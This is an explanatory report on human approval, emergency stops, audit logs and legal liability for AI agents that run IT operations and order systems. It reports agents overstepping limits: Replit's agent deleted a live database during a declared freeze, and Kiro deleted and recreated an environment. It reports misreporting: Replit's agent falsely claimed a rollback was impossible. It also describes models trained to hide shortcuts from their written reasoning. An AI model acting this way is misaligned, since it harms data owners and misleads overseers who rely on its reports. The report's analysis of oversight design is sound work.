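Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, leaves more to the customer. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and routine checks.

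The defaults do not quite match that advice. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. By June 2026, the agent's overall default was still Review, but it applied only to response plans and scheduled tasks that had no mode of their own, and both defaulted to Autonomous. An engineer who writes a response plan for production incidents and keeps the default therefore gets the mode that Microsoft advises against.

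In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and team chat messages without asking for approval, and customers who want a check on those have to add it separately. As a result, the agent may need approval for a restart, which is usually easy to recover from, but not for an email, which can't be undone.

### Levels of autonomy

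*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant advises the agent along the way. An approver becomes involved only when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action. An observer can watch and use an emergency stop.

On this scale, the user of AWS DevOps Agent is an approver when the agent makes changes. The user of Azure SRE Agent is an approver in Review mode and an observer in Autonomous mode. Microsoft also offers a ReadOnly mode, which shows that the scale does not measure how much damage an agent can do. An agent that can only read is highly autonomous if it runs all night without supervision, but it can do little damage.

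One level of authority for a whole agent is also too coarse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, while always requiring approval for a minimum set of actions. Success in one class does not count as evidence for another, so a hundred successful restarts would not justify letting an agent issue refunds.

Microsoft similarly advises customers to watch the agent's proposals in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. But a short record of approvals is weak evidence about rare harm. If one restart in 50 causes damage, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 restarts cause none. A reviewer who approves proposals without reading them would also produce a record of consistent approval.

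### Replit and the unenforced freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the contents of the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

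Like PocketOS's safety rules, the freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and no program held the command until Lemkin approved it. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Jarmak draws the same distinction between an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, and an effective gate, where the decision controls what can run next. Engineers can test whether a gate is effective by rejecting a harmless request and checking that the agent cannot carry it out by any route. Under AWS's design, the agent would have no credentials for the rejected change. At Replit, the same test would have shown that Lemkin's refusal did not stop the agent from changing the database.

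### When review is worth its cost

Review pays when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

p × q × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the action would do harm, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of the review and the delay. The table applies the rule to two actions, using invented numbers.

| Illustrative figures | Restarting a failed payment service | Deleting a customer database without a backup |
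|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of catching it, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Loss, *L* | £500 | £500,000 |
| Average loss prevented, *p × q × L* | £5 | £5,000 |
| Cost of review and delay, *c* | £1,005 | £25 |

An engineer paid £60 an hour needs five minutes to check the restart, but the request waits ten minutes before anyone sees it, and the shop loses £100 in sales for each minute of that wait. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only £10 of loss on average, so the agent should restart the service without asking. The deletion can wait at no cost, and 25 minutes of careful checking prevents an average loss of £5,000. Review would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only one harmful deletion in a hundred.

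The answer depends on the situation as well as the type of action. If the payment service were only slow and waiting cost nothing, the restart would break even at £5.

Review can also be worthwhile and still leave too much risk. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful deletions, the shop still loses an average of £5,000 per deletion. It could forbid the agent to delete databases, as AWS does, or have ordinary code make a backup first. If the backup cut the loss from a wrong deletion to £2,000, review would prevent an average loss of only £20, less than the £25 it costs. This calculation leaves out good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, which would make review less attractive.

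### What reviewers miss

*q* is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Refusing is therefore rare enough for approving to become a habit, though the figure does not prove that users are careless, since most requests may deserve approval.

Users also want to be asked less often as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had partly replaced approving actions with watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. That works when the agent makes a bad edit to a file they can restore, but not when it deletes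 a database in seconds.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. These percentages do not transfer to engineers who review repairs, because they have different evidence and habits, but the experiment shows that even experts can follow a wrong suggestion in work they normally do well.

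A company can test how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting some that ordinary code will block even if a reviewer approves them. Routine work contains too few errors to measure this reliably. In Jarmak's example about automated graders, a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted errors, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

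Unnecessary approval requests can also make people less likely to catch harmful actions. Suppose the shop asks its engineers to approve every restart, and the extra requests cut their chance of catching a bad deletion from 50% to 10%. The average loss per deletion would then rise from £5,000 to £9,000.

### Whether people can keep up

Chen and colleagues built STRATUS to repair services without human intervention. They argue that failures are normal in large clouds, where a single computing cluster can have hundreds of machine failures and thousands of disk failures. Engineers now decide which alerts to act on, which tools to use and which repair to try. A few minutes of outage can be expensive, and Chen and colleagues consider this reliance on engineers one of the main reasons clouds struggle to recover quickly.

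*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The chance is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would raise it to 61%, but at 30 seconds a step, the checking would take more than eight hours. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel such waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

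Greenlight, an AWS service in preview since December 2026, turns a company's rules into logic and checks an agent's actions against them. People would then spend their time on the rules instead of on each action, though someone would still have to notice a missing or badly translated rule. AWS's own DevOps Agent requires consent for every change.

The number of failures makes the case for removing people from repairs look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues did not compare STRATUS with engineers who had an agent's help. At Kuaishou, an agent system cut the average time to find a cause by about 40 minutes while engineers kept control of the repair, so an approval that takes a few minutes may lose only a small part of that gain. Agents' repairs also still fail often enough in tests that a second opinion is useful.

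The two sides disagree less about irreversible actions. The case for letting STRATUS work without people depends on it being able to undo its actions reliably, so it does not cover deleting a database without a backup. They mainly disagree about reversible changes to live systems, where the harm from waiting varies from one outage to the next.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, a series of outages hit Amazon's online shop. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, one on 2 March reportedly led to about 120,000 lost orders and another on 5 March to 6.3 million. Amazon then reportedly introduced stricter rules for 90 days on about 335 of its most important retail systems, including ordering and payments. Engineers making critical changes had to get additional approvals, document the changes and pass automated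 reliability checks.

These rules reportedly covered critical changes in general. The Financial Times had also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies requiring this.

Amazon also disputes the role of AI in the outages. On its company blog, it said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems had allowed to spread too far. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's more specific explanation that an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor,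 and someone had removed the phrase from the second.

Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept in full, because by its own account the engineer followed wrong advice from the agent. But the incident gives little reason to simply add a person, since a person already stood between the agent and the system. A second engineer who read only the agent's explanation could have made the same mistake. An approval request is more useful if it includes evidence that the agent did not write, such as the current settings, the result of a dry run and the date of any document behind the advice.

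### Stopping an agent safely

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models like insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven rules for running models inside companies. One requires an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task. Nadella's essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), argues that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model. A stop button that only sends the agent a message would not meet this requirement, because the agent could ignore the message, as Replit's agent ignored the freeze.

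Stopping an agent quickly matters because agents build on their mistakes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, on how an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Ending the program that runs the model is only part of stopping an agent.

Stopping an agent first requires revoking its credentials, including any it has passed to other agents. Otherwise a copy of the agent, or a command it started earlier, can keep making changes. Temporary AWS credentials normally stay valid until they expire, so an administrator has to add a policy that denies requests from existing sessions.

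Next, someone has to halt the work already waiting. If the refund agent has queued 300 refunds, the payment service will keep paying them after the agent has stopped. Scheduled retries will also still run, and Kubernetes controllers will keep applying the last configuration the agent declared. The stop should also cancel open approval requests, or an engineer who presses Approve an hour later could restart the work.

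The last requirement is that stopping an agent leaves all unfinished work in a known state, because an abrupt stop can do harm. In an example from Chen and colleagues, STRATUS upgrades a service by shutting down all its copies, changing the settings and starting three new copies. The severity score rises from 15 to 22 during the repair and ends at 11. If an engineer stops the agent after the first command, customers have no service, which is worse than the original fault or the finished repair. A separate program should then restore the saved settings or complete the upgrade.

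That program needs its own credentials, because the stop has just revoked the agent's. Jarmak warns more generally that a recovery procedure can pass its tests even if it depends on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery.

A shop benefits from having both a pause and an emergency stop. A pause lets the agent finish or undo its current transaction but start nothing new, which is suitable when an upgrade looks doubtful. An emergency stop immediately cuts off the agent's access, for example when it is deleting data. The staff who take over after an emergency stop need a record of which steps of each unfinished order succeeded, which failed and which have an unknown outcome. They should treat an interrupted charge like one whose reply was lost.

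## Who is answerable for what an agent does

After a failure, engineers can often restore a service within hours, but the company may still have to explain what happened and pay for the damage. When an agent is involved, people can agree on what happened and still disagree about who was at fault. In early 2026, for example, Amazon and some of its employees gave opposite explanations of an outage involving the company's own coding agent.

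### The Kiro outage

The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in mid-December 2025. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

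Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. A second person would normally have had to approve the change, but these engineers did not need approval. One senior employee described this outage and an earlier one as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied on its company blog that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role, the set of permissions that AWS grants to a person or program, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. The outage affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding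 Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS added that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

The earlier outage is also disputed. Employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to dispute which business the event affected, not whether it happened.

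The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon's post does not mention the deletion, so it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, gives both versions. However, its automatic classification has only one field for the main cause, filled in as "AI", so it cannot record both an agent's choice and a permission setting.

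### Cause, duty and payment

The employees who spoke to the newspaper mostly described what caused the outage, while Amazon mostly described which safeguard should have prevented it. Liability for the harm is a separate question, and a company may have to pay even if it made no mistake.

If the employees' account is right, the outage had at least two causes, and each side identified one of them. AWS would have rejected the deletion if the role had been narrower, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair.

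Amazon's further claim that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" is harder to support. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but as Gizmodo pointed out, no engineer did. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures comparing how often engineers and agents with similar access make destructive changes. It would need that comparison to show that the agent made no difference.

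The duty to prevent the outage was divided among several parties:

- **The engineer** let the agent work without intervening. But "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer may not have known how much the role allowed, and no system demanded a second approval.
- **The deploying company** controls roles and approvals. Amazon made peer review compulsory for production access after the outage, and it could have done so before.
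- **The agent's vendor** decides what the agent does by default and which actions need separate confirmation. Kiro's default protects customers only while they keep it. AWS's DevOps Agent, described in the previous section, will not delete databases or storage even with approval, so a stricter design is possible.
- **The model's developer** can train and test a model to avoid reckless deletions and warn vendors about known weaknesses. It cannot see which permissions a customer's engineers will grant. Neither account names the model Kiro was using.

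Amazon was both the vendor and the deploying company, so the "user" in "user error" was also Amazon. Neither account mentions a claim for compensation.

In the PocketOS case, the parties were separate companies. PocketOS chose the agent, Cursor supplied it, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway ran the interface that carried out the deletion. The car rental firms bought their service from PocketOS, so they would normally seek a remedy from PocketOS. Whether PocketOS could then recover anything from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway would depend on its contracts with them and on the law.

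### The record an investigation needs

Suppose a customer of the lamp shop asks for a refund on order 1842, and the agent refunds £40 on order 1824, which belongs to someone else. To find out why, the shop needs a record like this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | Refund agent, run 7731 | Which agent acted, and what else it did in that run |
| Delegating person | The support manager | Who gave the agent the task and its authority |
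| Model and prompt version | The exact model release, and version 12 of the shop's instructions | Whether the error began after a change |
| Call and arguments | Refund £40, order 1824 | What the agent requested |
| State before and after | Order 1824 paid, then refunded; order 1842 unchanged | What harm occurred and what staff must correct |
| Approvals | None required below £50 | Who had a chance to stop the refund |

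The record also needs to include the replies the agent received. If the customer wrote 1842 and the order service returned 1842, the model probably copied the number wrongly. If the order service returned 1824, the order service is at fault, and a different model would probably have made the same refund. If an engineer changed the instructions the day before and similar errors began that morning, the shop should check the new instructions first.

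If a person approved the refund, the shop should keep a record of what that person saw as well as their answer. The reviewer had a fair chance to notice the error if the approval request showed both order numbers, but not if it showed only "refund £40 to the customer". In the second case, more of the duty to prevent the mistake falls on whoever designed the request.

No single company is likely to hold all the records needed to explain what an agent did. The payment service can log the call, but a standard MCP request does not include the customer's note or the agent's plan. The shop's program has those, while the model's provider knows exactly which release of the model answered. An identifier for each task, like the one proposed in *Tracking State Footprints*, would let the shop match these records. The shop has to collect them as the task runs, because a replay may produce different results.

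Ordinary code should write the record, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change the record. Otherwise an agent that deletes the wrong volume could delete the evidence too. Call arguments and replies contain customers' personal details, so the shop has to limit who can read the record and how long it is kept.

### Identity and delegation

Companies often give programs a service account, an identity that belongs to no particular person. Suppose three agents and two scripts share an account called "shop-ops". The payment service's log shows that shop-ops refunded order 1824 at 14:02, and any of the five could have done it. Comparing times with other logs may help, but not if two agents were issuing refunds in the same minute. Disabling the account to block the faulty agent would also stop the other four programs.

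When an agent uses an engineer's own login, the log records its commands under the name of someone who may never have seen them. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, but neither account of the deletion establishes whether Kiro also acted under the engineer's identity. If it did, the access log would show the engineer deleting the environment and would seem to support "user error", whether the engineer or Kiro had chosen to delete it.

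*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020, distinguishes impersonation, where a service cannot tell the agent from the person, from delegation, where the agent presents a token that names both itself and the person whose authority it is using. If the agent hands the task to a second agent, a new token can name the second as the current actor and keep the first in a nested entry. The log of the wrong refund could then show that the refund agent acted for the support manager and had received the task from the order agent.

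A delegated token does not show whether the manager understood what the agent might do, and it can mislead if another program gets hold of it. The PocketOS agent used a token that Crane had created for managing web domains, so a log based on that token alone would have pointed to him. The audit trail is more reliable if the program around the model requests a new token for each run and never shows it to the model.

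### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can give investigators a lead. If the refund agent wrote that order 1824 was the customer's latest, investigators know to check the order lookup. But the text can leave out what the model actually did.

Training can make such omissions more likely. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as skipping a required check. The model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. In the second case, anyone who reads only the reasoning will overestimate how well the training worked.

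A shop that buys an agent usually cannot check how the developer trained the model. It therefore cannot conclude that the agent took no shortcuts just because none appear in the agent's reasoning.

An agent's explanations written after the event are even less reliable. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. When an agent's account differs from the recorded calls and the state of the services, investigators should rely on the calls and the state.

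### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with duties, and it distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A shop that builds its own agent can be both. Under Article 2, providers outside the EU must also comply if they supply systems there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the amended text).

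The most relevant duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 14, the provider must design it so that people can oversee and interrupt it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

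None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. One reason was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

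High-risk systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even so, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that installs a high-risk agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without the Act's logging duty, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

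Most agents that handle orders or repair services will probably stay outside these duties even after 2027. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this category narrowly, so even an agent that repairs a large cloud may not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the company using it must be officially designated as a critical entity.

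In the Commission's examples, AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre would be high-risk, but AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load would not. On this reading, an autoscaler like ORACL is not high-risk, and an agent like STRATUS probably isn't either, even if its mistake could take down thousands of shops.

The boundary is less certain because the July regulation came after the draft. The regulation excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance, but it counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that repairs the services behind an emergency telephone line might meet that description, although it would still have to fit one of the Act's high-risk categories.

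An agent's status can also change with its task. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lamp shop could bring its order agent under the high-risk rules by letting it decide which customers may pay in instalments. The amending regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this does not make every agent high-risk.

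Companies that provide or use ordinary agents still have some duties under the Act. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies must also take steps to help their staff understand AI. Neither rule requires the shop to log a refund or repay the customer who lost it.

### Compensation under EU product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

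Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Data used for professional purposes is excluded, as is property used only for such purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed for its lost bookings, because it is a company and the data was professional. A lamp customer who pays twice could not claim either, because a wrong charge is not one of these kinds of damage. Both might still have claims under national law or a contract.

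The loss of a private person's photographs is a better example of what the directive covers. Suppose an online storage company uses an agent to repair its services, and the agent deletes a family's pictures along with their backups. If the storage service is defective, the family can claim from the company that makes it. A court might also treat the agent, or the model inside it, as a defective component and hold its manufacturer liable. The family could then recover the full amount from any of the liable companies, which would divide the cost among themselves under national law. The family could be compensated for the sentimental loss only if national law allows it.

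The argument over Kiro would be different in such a case. A manufacturer still owes the victim the same amount when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. If the agent was defective, its vendor could not reduce the family's claim by blaming the storage company for a misconfigured role. The vendor could still argue that the agent was not defective and that the role was the only problem.

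It will be hard to decide when an agent is defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. An agent may run the same code and model 1,000 times, succeed 999 times, and delete a family's photo library on the last run. The vendor could argue that nobody expects perfection. The family could reply that they were entitled to expect that no single mistake would erase both the photos and the backups.

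The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if they present a plausible claim, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

This helps less if the company never kept a log, because it can only disclose evidence that it has. But the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut either presumption, but it would have little evidence to do so without a record. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep the kind of record described above, even where the AI Act does not require one.

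### Proposals in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest on liability and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The other two are less relevant to a refund agent. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

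Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the customer who lost £40 might have a claim against the model's developer as well as the shop, if the final wording covered the model and the error. The argument for this is that one developer can correct a weakness that affects thousands of shops. But the developer has no say in whether a shop gives its agent unlimited access to refunds, and a shop that expects someone else to pay has less reason to set a cap. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the Act would not settle claims from agents in use now.

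### What contracts decide

For most agents that handle orders or repair ordinary services, responsibility depends mainly on contracts and general national law. A shop that uses such an agent has one contract with its customer and another with the agent's vendor. The vendor usually has a contract with the model's developer.

The customer's claim is normally against the shop, because the shop took the money. The shop has to correct a wrong charge whether the model, the vendor's software or its own instructions caused it. Its contract with the vendor determines how much of the loss it can pass on. If a fault in the vendor's software causes £24,000 in wrong refunds, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £6,000, the shop can recover at most £6,000 from the vendor. It bears the other £18,000 unless the recipients return the refunds. A cap on refunds at the payment service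 would protect the shop better than a claim against the vendor.

EU product law limits this freedom between companies and their customers. Where the revised directive applies, no contract can exclude or reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. The storage company in the earlier example could not avoid the family's claim with a clause in its terms of use, although it could agree with its suppliers on how to divide the cost.

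Contracts also determine who can obtain the evidence. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require suppliers of models, tools and services to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access they will give the provider. An ordinary shop has to negotiate these terms itself or accept the vendor's standard ones. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the shop finds the wrong refunds in its quarterly accounts, the shop may be unable to show that the vendor's software was at fault.

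The contract needs a separate clause for model updates. If a vendor replaces the model and the agent then starts misreading order numbers, the shop may owe its customers money even though it changed nothing. The contract can require the vendor to announce a new model in advance and keep the old one available while the shop tests it. It can also state who bears the loss if the vendor makes the change without notice.
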